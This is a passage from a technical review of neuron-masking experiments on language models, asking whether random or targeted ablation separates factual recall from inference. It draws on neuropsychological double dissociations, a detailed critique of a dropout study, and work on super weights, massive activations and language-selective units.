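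A neuron that seems specific to one fact may likewise have a general function that the other tests happened not to require. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. This is a reason to test language models with simple prompts that isolate one ability.

### Single and double dissociations

The hypothesis predicts that random masking will destroy recall and spare inference. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation, and it is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that allows walking but not running. Both need the knee, but running demands more of it. Recall might similarly demand more of a language model than inference does.

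Simulations of damaged networks suggest a more specific alternative. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria extends work that he and Nick Chater published in 1995. They trained networks with one hidden layer on regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular items, which are arbitrary pairings. Removing hidden units or connections at random generally made the networks fail on irregular items first. Regular items push the weights in the same direction during training, so their answers can withstand more damage.

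The pairing of a country with its capital is arbitrary, whereas the puzzle about wugs and daxes follows a rule that many other examples share. If the analogy holds, random masking could destroy recall before it destroys inference even in a fully distributed network, where no neurons are devoted to particular facts. A fair test would also have to account for how often each fact appeared in the training data, because the network in Bullinaria's simulations learned irregular items sooner than regular ones when the irregular items appeared twenty times as often.

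A double dissociation, in which one patient loses only the first ability and another loses only the second, is stronger evidence. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, whose 1955 definition also required the two patients to have damage in different places. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, because one of the patients can still do the harder task but not the easier one.

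The evidence that recall and inference rely on different components is stronger when each of two masks mainly lowers a different score. For example, one mask might leave recall at 90 and inference at 40, while another leaves recall at 40 and inference at 90, so neither mask simply does more damage than the other. The evidence is weaker if masking 10 per cent of neurons leaves recall at 90 and inference at 70, while masking 40 per cent leaves recall at 30 and inference at 45. The order has reversed, but both scores fall as more neurons are masked. This could happen if the two tasks drew on one shared resource in different ways, which neuropsychologists call a resource artefact.

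### Networks that dissociate without modules

Even a double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite impairments, can arise without a separate module for each task. One patient with a reading disorder read 55 per cent of abstract words but 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another read 13 and 67 per cent. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reproduced this kind of contrast in a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections that help the network settle on a meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections among meanings and depended less on the direct route from the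 letters.

Malharin and colleagues found deficits for both abstract and concrete words after damaging a single set of connections. Their network had only letter units and meaning units, and they masked 10 to 80 per cent of the connections between them in 100 copies. Most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. By the traditional standard, one case of each is enough for a double dissociation. But the copies differed only in their random starting weights and masks, so the exceptions may be the tails of a bell curve, as in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*.

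Bullinaria and Chater had already traced some earlier double dissociations to the small size of the networks. An output depends on a sum of positive and negative contributions. In a network with few hidden units, one unit's contribution can be larger than the whole sum, so removing that unit changes the answer drastically and the unit acts as a module. This was common with 30 hidden units and rare with 100. As the networks grew, the double dissociations turned into single ones. Avoiding the problem could take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units needed for the task. A language model is vastly larger, but its size does not prevent the problem if a few neurons dominate a particular answer, as they do in recall if the hypothesis is correct.

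Bullinaria later found an exception in a network with 100 hidden units. He obtained a full double dissociation by making irregular items about thirty times as frequent as regular ones and comparing different kinds and amounts of damage. He thinks he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call the two damaged sites modules.

### Why dissociations still count as evidence

Davies accepts that a double dissociation can't prove that two modules exist, but points out that no evidence in any science entails an explanatory theory. On his account, a double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain it better than the alternatives do, and the simulations are valuable because they supply more alternatives. Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general principle, but he too thinks particular findings can challenge particular theories.

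A recent experiment counts against several of the alternative explanations. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of each model's neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with values from an altered prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

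The contrast held for every domain and in both directions, so a difference in difficulty is a poor explanation. Replacing the neurons' activations with zeros or with averages gave similar results. Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. None of the four domains was factual recall, so the experiment does not show whether recall and multi-step inference dissociate in the same way.

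## Did random masking show that recall breaks while reasoning survives?

*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, March 2026) states the hypothesis most directly. It reports that random masking, in the form of heavy dropout, lowered the scores of 19 small language models by 27 percentage points on "memory" questions but by only 1 point on "reasoning" questions. However, the models scored no better than chance on the reasoning questions even before masking, so those scores had almost no room to fall.

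### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training to measure how certain a network is of its answer. The user runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a new random mask, and checks how much the outputs vary. If a model answers "true" in 97 of 100 passes, the answer hardly depends on which units are masked, but if it answers "true" in only 55, the answer deserves little trust.

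Their justification is that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. Each masked pass is then roughly a sample from that distribution. Researchers call the method Monte Carlo dropout, after the term for calculation by repeated random sampling. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) found that it helps detect inputs that a transformer is likely to get wrong.

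Users of the method usually combine the passes into one prediction, but Caiado and Hahsler scored each of 100 passes separately and averaged the scores. An item that a model gets right in 60 passes therefore counts as 0.6, whereas a majority vote would count it as fully correct. Averaging suits a masking experiment because it measures the effect of a typical single mask.

### The experiment and its explanation

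The 19 models have between about 4 million and 355 million parameters. Fourteen are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and often serve as classifiers. The other five, from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, predict the next token.

Caiado and Hahsler made 1,000 true-or-false items. Half come from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and pair a question with either its correct answer or the answer to a different question. The other half come from HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and pair a scene with either its real ending or a wrong one. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 800 items and tested it on the other 200, 100 of each kind.

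They varied two dropout rates, one for attention and one for the MLP block, which they label FFN. The table gives the average accuracy of the 19 models.

| Attention dropout | "FFN" dropout | "Memory" (SQuAD) | "Reasoning" (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

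They suggest as "one possibility" that a model needs precise activations to retrieve a fact, so masking 60 per cent of its neurons destroys the circuit that stores, for example, the capital of France. Reasoning, on this account, uses distributed and redundant representations, so enough pathways survive. They later call this a "mechanistic insight", but acknowledge when discussing limitations that their evidence is behavioural and that they don't know which circuits dropout disrupts.

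The paper's abstract and conclusion report different results. The abstract gives losses of 27 points and 1 point, which match the first and last rows of the table. The conclusion gives losses of 8.7 and 2.3 points, but no two rows differ by either amount. The conclusion also extends the asymmetry to every architecture tested, although the paper gives separate memory and reasoning scores for only a few models.

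### Correcting for guessing

Half of the items are true, so a model that guesses will score about 0.50. Without dropout, the average reasoning score was 0.508. If dropout had reduced performance to guessing, the score would have fallen by about 0.8 percentage points. It fell by 1.1.

Psychologists and test designers have a standard correction for this. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest, with probability c of guessing correctly. Its score is

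s = k + (1 − k)c,

which gives

k = (s − c)/(1 − c).

With c = 0.5, the memory score of 0.804 corresponds to knowing 61 per cent of the answers, and the score of 0.533 corresponds to knowing 7 per cent. As a share of the original margin over chance, the loss is

(0.304 − 0.033)/0.304 = 0.89,

or about 89 per cent. For reasoning, k starts at 1.6 per cent and ends slightly below zero. A percentage loss would mean nothing here, because the starting margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the score.

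The correction assumes that guesses are right half the time, but a model that always answers "true" scores the share of test items that are true. Caiado and Hahsler balanced true and false items in the full dataset, but they describe balancing the test split only by task. A random draw of 100 items could easily include 46 or 54 true ones, so even the remaining memory score of 0.533 may be no better than guessing.

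The small test set adds uncertainty. For a score near 0.5 on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so a model would need to score about 0.60 before one could be reasonably confident that it was doing better than chance. Averaging over 19 models helps less than one might expect, because they all answered the same 100 items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) presents statistical tests that can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 per cent, but on 100 items a single changed answer moves the score by one percentage point.

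At 0.1 dropout, the reasoning scores of the five best models had standard deviations of 0.045 to 0.053 from one pass to the next, close to the 0.05 that flipping a coin for each item would give. These models therefore seem to have changed many of their answers with every new mask, even though the average stayed near one half.

Those standard deviations call for caution because they are inconsistent. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its two task scores, so its standard deviation cannot be less than half the difference between the two tasks' standard deviations. For deberta-v3-small, the model with the highest overall accuracy, that minimum is 0.019, but the reported value is 0.016. Two other models also had odd results. ALBERT's score varied between passes when dropout was supposedly off, and GPT-Neo's didn't vary at all when dropout was on. Caiado and Hahsler treat GPT-Neo's result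 as evidence of stability, but it would also occur if the dropout setting had no effect on that model or if the model gave the same answer to every item.

### What the two tasks measure

The drop in memory accuracy is large and probably real, but it may not be a loss of factual recall, because SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer. Caiado and Hahsler cut each passage to 200 characters, which implies that the models were given the shortened passages. If a shortened passage still contained the answer, a model could take it from there instead of recalling it.

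A model may not even need the passage. The wrong answers belong to other questions, so "Marie Curie" might be one of the options for "In what year did the college open?" A model can reject that option because a year should be a number. Masking could therefore lower accuracy by disrupting reading, recall, or the matching of answers to question types, and the scores don't show which.

The HellaSwag items don't measure multi-step inference either. Suppose a man spreads shaving foam on his face, and the model must choose whether he then picks up a razor or climbs onto a roof. Choosing the razor requires knowing how such scenes usually go, but it doesn't require an intermediate result. This is arguably closer to recall than to the puzzle about wugs and daxes. Caiado and Hahsler call the task commonsense inference when they describe their method, but "logical inference" in the conclusion.

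How the items were built may even have pushed scores below chance. Each HellaSwag scene appears twice, once with the real ending and once with a wrong one, and the paper doesn't mention keeping the two versions together when splitting the data. In a random split, about four in five test items would have a twin with the opposite label in the training set. A model that had learned to associate a scene with "true" would then get its twin wrong.

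### Which activations dropout masked

The proposed explanation assumes that the experiment masked 60 per cent of the models' neurons. Caiado and Hahsler set the dropout rates through configuration fields in Hugging Face's Transformers software library. Code from an earlier version of the library than the one they used suggests that these fields do something else.

In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, one dropout field masks attention weights, which temporarily stops a token position from reading some of the other positions. The other field masks each MLP block's output after the block has summed its neurons' contributions, and no dropout acts on the neurons' own activations. This second field also masks the output of each attention block, the initial token vectors, and the summary vector that the final classifier reads. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*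 is similar, with one field for the outputs of both attention and MLP blocks. Neither model has a field that affects only the MLP blocks, so the "FFN" setting probably affected much more than those blocks.

Masking neurons has a different effect from masking outputs. Suppose one neuron writes (2, 4, 0, 2) and another writes (0, 0, 6, 2), so the block's output is (2, 4, 6, 4). Masking the first neuron removes its whole contribution and leaves (0, 0, 6, 2). Masking the first and third numbers of the output leaves (0, 4, 0, 4), before any rescaling, which keeps part of each neuron's contribution.

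The two kinds of masking affect a localised fact very differently. If a fact depends on one neuron, masking neurons at a rate of 0.6 switches that neuron off in 60 per cent of passes. Output masking leaves about 40 per cent of the numbers the neuron writes intact in each pass, so it never switches the neuron off completely. In BERT's base model, a neuron writes 768 numbers. If a later component relies equally on all of them, the earlier formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of √(768 × 0.4/0.6), or about 23. A fact stored in a single neuron would therefore respond to output masking much as a widely distributed one would. Even with better tasks, a drop in recall under output masking would not show that facts depend on a few neurons.

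The drop could also come from the final classification step. In BERT, the "FFN" setting at 0.6 would remove 60 per cent of the vector the classifier uses to decide between true and false, and the classifier was trained for only 250 updates. The earlier layers might still represent the right answer.

It is also unclear whether Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model once or separately for each of the five dropout settings. They describe fine-tuning each model and then testing it at all five, but also describe setting the dropout rates before loading the model. If they fine-tuned a separate copy for each setting, heavy dropout may have prevented the models from learning the SQuAD task.

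### Two models with reasoning scores above chance

At least one model could do the reasoning task, although the average score doesn't show it. With dropout of 0.1, deberta-v3-small scored 0.922 on memory and 0.669 on reasoning. Its reasoning score is more than three standard errors above chance, which is unlikely to be luck even for the best of 19 models. The other 18 models averaged 0.482 on reasoning.

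Caiado and Hahsler give this model's separate reasoning and memory scores only at a dropout rate of 0.1, so we can't tell whether heavier dropout affected the two tasks differently. If reasoning had stayed near 0.67 while memory fell towards 0.5, something in the model would have protected reasoning but not memory. The average of 0.497 at the heaviest setting is compatible with that outcome, but also with both scores falling to 0.5.

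For the larger deberta-v3-base, the published figures only put bounds on the effect of dropout. Its overall accuracy without dropout, which is the average of the two task scores, was 0.800. The two scores therefore add up to 1.6, and since memory cannot exceed 1, reasoning must have been at least 0.600. At 0.1 dropout, the model scored 0.938 on memory and 0.462 on reasoning. Light dropout therefore lowered reasoning by at least 13.8 points and memory by at most 6.2, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

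One model and 100 items per task are weak evidence, and if each setting had its own fine-tuning run, the comparison is between two differently trained copies of the model. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that reasoning remained fairly stable in the five models whose overall accuracy fell most, since deberta-v3-base is one of them.

The study is more informative about Monte Carlo dropout as a practical tool. Ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off than with it set to 0.1. The worst affected was a version of RoBERTa already trained on SQuAD, whose overall accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497, which is chance. In their abstract, Caiado and Hahsler call all ten losses severe, but the fifth largest was only 4.4 points. Their advice to check a model's accuracy before using the method is sensible, whatever the reason for the losses.

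### Networks that memorised random labels

An older experiment gives more support to the idea that memory is fragile. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on datasets with some or all of the labels shuffled. A shuffled label is unrelated to what is in the picture, so a network can learn it only by memorising the picture. The researchers then switched off more and more units, in ten different random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images.

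Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, as units were removed, than those trained on true labels. This held for a small network that recognised handwritten digits and for two larger networks trained on photographs. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result in the two smallest of the three, so the result did not depend on removing whole units. All the networks started near 100 per cent accuracy and had equal room to fall, which made the comparison fairer in this respect than the one in the language-model study.

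However, the contrast between memorising and generalising differs from that between recall and inference. A network that recognises a cat in a new photograph has generalised without performing multi-step inference. A language model that names the capital of Norway in response to an unfamiliar wording has both recalled a fact and generalised. Morcos and colleagues compared separate networks with different training data, whereas the hypothesis concerns two abilities within one network.

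Their explanation doesn't rely on localised storage either. Arbitrary labels share no rule that allows a compact solution, so a network that memorises them has to use more of its capacity, and a random ablation is more likely to hit a unit it needs. On this account, memorised items are fragile because they take up many units. This agrees with the survival formulas, in which a fact that needs more neurons is easier to destroy.

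Morcos and colleagues also found this effect without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled photographs, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best to new images withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Reliance on individual units therefore varies even among networks that learn the same task from the same examples.

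Morcos and colleagues also tested whether dropout in training removes the difference. They trained networks to classify digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Whether the labels were true or shuffled, the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units reached the rate used in training. Beyond that point, the memorising networks, which were trained on shuffled labels, lost accuracy much faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand the masking used in training by storing just enough copies of the information.

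The memory scores in the language-model study follow a similar pattern. The average fell by about 1 point at a masking rate of 0.1, which is typical in training, and by 27 points at 0.6. Some of the larger fall may have occurred because the masks were far heavier than any the models had learned to tolerate.

### Random masking in larger models

Later studies have used random masks on much larger models, mostly as controls for targeted masking. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed small random sets of neurons and measured the effect on several abilities. They define a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix in an MLP or attention block, which is broader than the definition used here. The table gives accuracy before and after random masking on three tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, MATH-500 has difficult mathematics problems, and MGSM has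 school-level word problems in several languages.

| Model | Units masked | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 | 0.530 → 0.518 | 0.720 → 0.540 | 0.684 → 0.616 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 0.821 → 0.824 | 0.942 → 0.638 | 0.842 → 0.856 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11,483 | 0.865 → 0.842 | 0.972 → 0.826 | 0.930 → 0.854 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 42 | 0.410 → 0.401 | 0.236 → 0.204 | 0.300 → 0.262 |
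| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.713 → 0.706 | 0.496 → 0.486 | 0.792 → 0.770 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 96 | 0.387 → 0.373 | 0.438 → 0.440 | 0.468 → 0.462 |

Five of the six models lost more points on MATH-500 than on MMLU. This would contradict the hypothesis if MMLU measured only recall, but many of its questions also require reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost 30 points on MATH-500 but gained slightly on MGSM, although both require several steps of calculation. MATH-500's harder problems may leave less margin for error, or the random set may have included a unit that matters for long solutions.

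Randomly removing attention heads has similar effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K by about 6 per cent, but its MMLU score by only 0.2 per cent and its HellaSwag score by 0.8 per cent. The maths loss varied too much between trials for the ranking of the three losses to be certain, but there is no sign that multi-step problems are unusually robust.

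Reasoning can survive some random damage. *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) tested written solutions to 250 GSM8K problems, which are hard to solve by guessing. At a dropout setting of 0.10, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 91.2 per cent when the dropout was diffuse, but to 78.8 per cent when it came in concentrated bursts. The experiment had no matching test of recall, so it can't show whether recall would have suffered more.

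Some of the damage in such tests may also have little to do with reasoning. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a final answer to 98.8 per cent of the problems when intact, 94.0 per cent under diffuse dropout and 90.4 per cent under bursts. A problem without a final answer counts as wrong even if most of the reasoning was sound.

Models also differ in how much random damage they tolerate. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing random attention heads sharply reduced a Mistral model's accuracy on logic problems, while the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell much less. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that dropping 1 per cent of the outputs of upper MLP layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1 to 67.5 per cent. When random noise was added to the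 activations instead, accuracy was 70.8 per cent. Many large models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers, so the Bayesian justification for Monte Carlo dropout doesn't easily apply to them.

Removing even one random attention head can greatly lower a model's score. In a preliminary test, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed random heads from the early layers, one at a time, from a model that solved 68.8 per cent of GSM8K problems. Two of the three removals changed the score by less than 2 points, and the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The paper draws no conclusion from so few trials. It proposes comparing any chosen head with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers, while checking that the model still produces answers in the required format.

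## Why is random masking often harmless when a few chosen neurons are fatal?

Most units in a language model contribute little to any one prediction, but a few produce values that all the later layers depend on. A small random mask usually misses those few. Researchers who look for them can make a model with 72 billion parameters produce gibberish by switching off three units.

### Finding the critical units

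Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for neurons that are fatal to mask. They measured damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Their search begins with a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They add random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, record how much each unit's activation changes, and repeat this 100 times. They then rank the units by average change and zero the first, the first two, the first three and so on, until perplexity reaches ten times its original value.

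In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, masking three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. The paper's headline figure, a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B, where masking three units raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of only about 256,000. The damaged model's far higher perplexity means it was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

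Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was less fragile. The search had to mask 45 units, and perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101. For a given model, the search found the same units whether the passage was in English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. Masking the units found in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was also fatal to the base model, so later training had not changed which units were critical.

Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion "neurons" in the 72B model, but they include activations at several points in the attention and MLP blocks. Counting only hidden MLP units, as this report does, the model has about 2.4 million neurons (80 layers of 29,568). Most of the critical units are in the first and last few layers and belong to the down-projection, which multiplies each activation aᵢ by its output weights vᵢ and adds up the results, so they seem to be single numbers in an MLP block's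 output rather than hidden units.

Zeroing randomly chosen hidden units was mostly harmless. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing ten left perplexity at 17.9, and zeroing 100 raised it to 18.3 on average. With 1,000, the average over 100 trials was 113, but the standard deviation was 191. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a spread this wide means that some masks did far more damage than the rest, perhaps because they happened to include important units.

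### Super weights and massive activations

In an earlier paper, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and the model generated gibberish. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 per cent. Without that one weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

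This super weight is an output weight of one neuron in an early layer. The neuron has a large activation, and the super weight multiplies it, which puts a huge number in one dimension of the residual stream. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so that number persists through the rest of the model. Researchers call such values massive activations. According to the summary in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they occur at certain kinds of token and in very few dimensions, and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in one layer and links their origin to that layer's normalisation and weights.

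Before a block receives the residual vector, normalisation rescales it, commonly by dividing it by its root mean square. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, all of size 1 except for a single 1,000. Its root mean square is about 15.7, so after rescaling the large number becomes 64 and the others become 0.06. If masking removes the large number, the root mean square falls to 1 and the others stay at 1. The next block therefore receives 4,095 numbers at about sixteen times their usual size.

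Attention also depends on massive activations. An attention head's weights on the tokens it reads must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads put most of this weight on the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the vector a head copies from that token is small, so attending to it adds little. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that massive activations concentrate attention on such tokens. Without massive activations, a head would presumably spread its attention over other tokens and copy information that the model doesn't need.

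In the same paper, a version of GPT-2 trained with an explicit bias term in the attention calculation had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard version. Language models therefore don't need these fragile units, which are one solution to a technical problem in the attention mechanism.

But massive activations explain only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy rose back to about 50 per cent, which made up less than half of the loss.

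A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in each. Zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But Qin and colleagues found critical units in instruction-tuned versions of three of those five models, so the second test may have removed the wrong weights.

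Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts, can also depend on a very small part of the network. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies an extremely small group of experts that is pivotal to the forward pass.

### Why the collapse is sudden

Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical units they had found in two small Llama models. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

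| Critical units masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

They describe the four units as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends critically on the others, although the remaining ones can partly compensate. Such a circuit should fail when it loses any one unit, yet these models kept working with only one of the four left. The results look more like redundancy, in which any one unit is nearly enough. Masking one unit at a time would therefore have made all four seem unimportant.

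Yu and colleagues' index of super weights suggests how this redundancy could arise. OLMo-7B has four super weights, in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, all of which write to the same position in the residual stream. If critical units likewise supply one shared large value, a large value remains until the last of them is removed.

A further test by Qin and colleagues supports this explanation. They multiplied the activations of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors. Perplexity was 5.5 in the intact model, 6.1 with the activations halved, 2,194 with them at 0.3 of their normal value, and 3.9 million with them at zero. Reversing their sign at full size raised it only to 25.8. Later layers seem to depend on a large value there, but its exact size and even its sign matter much less. Normalisation would have this effect. In the vector of 4,096 numbers, halving the 1,000 changes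 its rescaled value only from 63.9 to 63.5, and reversing its sign leaves the other rescaled numbers unchanged.

Qin and colleagues argue against normalisation as the cause. They removed the normalisation step from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B at a time, and masking the critical units was still catastrophic. But the other layers kept their normalisation, so the test doesn't rule out a combined effect across layers. The collapse was also the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not a dependence on large values. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the collapse is linked to the attention given to the first token.

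### Units that respond to language

Masking units chosen for what they respond to can also cause great damage. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a localiser from neuroscience, a test that finds the language areas of a person's brain. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner, and the language areas are those that respond more strongly to the sentences.

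AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a Llama model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096. They then selected the units with the highest t-values, which measure the difference between a unit's average activation on the two kinds of text relative to the variation within each kind.

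Researchers located language-selective units in 18 models and tested the effect of ablating them in ten. With the top 1 per cent ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". When the same number of random units were ablated instead, it continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", as it did when intact. Ablating even 0.125 per cent of units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests when those units were language-selective. The effect size, the drop in score divided by the spread of scores, was 0.8 for language-selective units and 0.1 for random ones.

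The random units came from those that weren't selected, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that some of these may also have been quite selective for language. The contrast is therefore good evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't show that language depends on them alone.

Localisers for other abilities were less reliable. Units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic seemed specialised for demanding problems in only three of ten models. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that people with damage to their language areas can often still calculate and reason, whereas a language model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails at any task given in words.

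Smaller groups of neurons can have narrower effects. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating neurons selected for a part of speech changed between 22 per cent (nouns) and 59 per cent (adjectives) of grammatical labels, while ablating random neurons changed at most 5 per cent. These results don't show how selectively masking can remove facts about one person or place.

### The chance of hitting a critical unit

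Suppose a model has a million neurons, three of which are critical, and losing any one of the three is fatal. If each neuron is masked with probability p, the mask hits at least one critical neuron with probability

1 − (1 − p)³.

The chance of losing at least one of the three neurons is about 3 per cent at p = 0.01 and about 94 per cent at p = 0.6. If the model fails only when it loses all three, the probability of failure is p³, which is far smaller. The table compares these two cases and adds a set of four neurons that must all be lost, as in the small Llama models.

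| Masking probability p | Any one of 3 is fatal | Only all 3 are fatal | Only all 4 are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 22% | 13% |

Model size does not affect these figures, but it matters when the experimenter masks a fixed number of units. Qin and colleagues compared their method with random masks of up to 1,000 units in their largest models. In a model with 1.1 billion units, a random mask of 1,000 has about three chances in a million of hitting any of three critical units, so their ten trials were almost certain to miss them.

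A mask that destroys something every answer depends on will destroy both recall and inference. When Qin and colleagues masked the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model's score fell from 0.37 to zero on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and from 0.44 to zero on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The model answered "What is the capital of France?" and "What is 2 + 2?" with strings of backslashes. This doesn't mean that the seven units store the name of the French capital or do arithmetic.

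Light and heavy masking therefore test different things. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on recall and 60 per cent on inference, and masking harms it only by hitting any of three critical neurons, which reduces both scores to zero. At p = 0.01, nearly every mask leaves the model intact, and the average scores over many masks are 77.6 and 58.2 per cent. At p = 0.6, the averages are 5.1 and 3.8 per cent. Heavy masking tests whether the model can still produce language at all, and the result would be the same however the model stored its facts.

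A general collapse could also explain why the models that Caiado and Hahsler tested scored close to chance on both tasks at a dropout rate of 0.6. Their dropout seems likely to have masked block outputs. If so, it could delete a massive activation, because a massive activation is a single number in the vector. GPT-2, one of the model families they tested, has massive activations.

Experimenters could reduce this problem by locating the critical units first and leaving them out of every mask. They could also measure perplexity on ordinary text after each mask, and compare recall with inference only for masks that leave perplexity nearly unchanged.

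## Can masking a few neurons erase a fact?

Masking the few units that all later layers depend on removes every ability at once, so it can't show whether a fact has its own neurons. A better test is to mask neurons chosen for a single fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and check whether the model loses only that fact. Researchers have tried this since 2021. Masking a handful of chosen neurons usually makes the right answer less likely without removing it. The largest losses so far came from an intervention stronger than masking, and they affected recall of facts about a person or place in general rather than just one fact.

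### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in the base version of BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences. Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(a) be the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin" when neuron i has activation a, and let āᵢ be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt. Its attribution score is

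Attrᵢ = āᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(t·āᵢ) dt,

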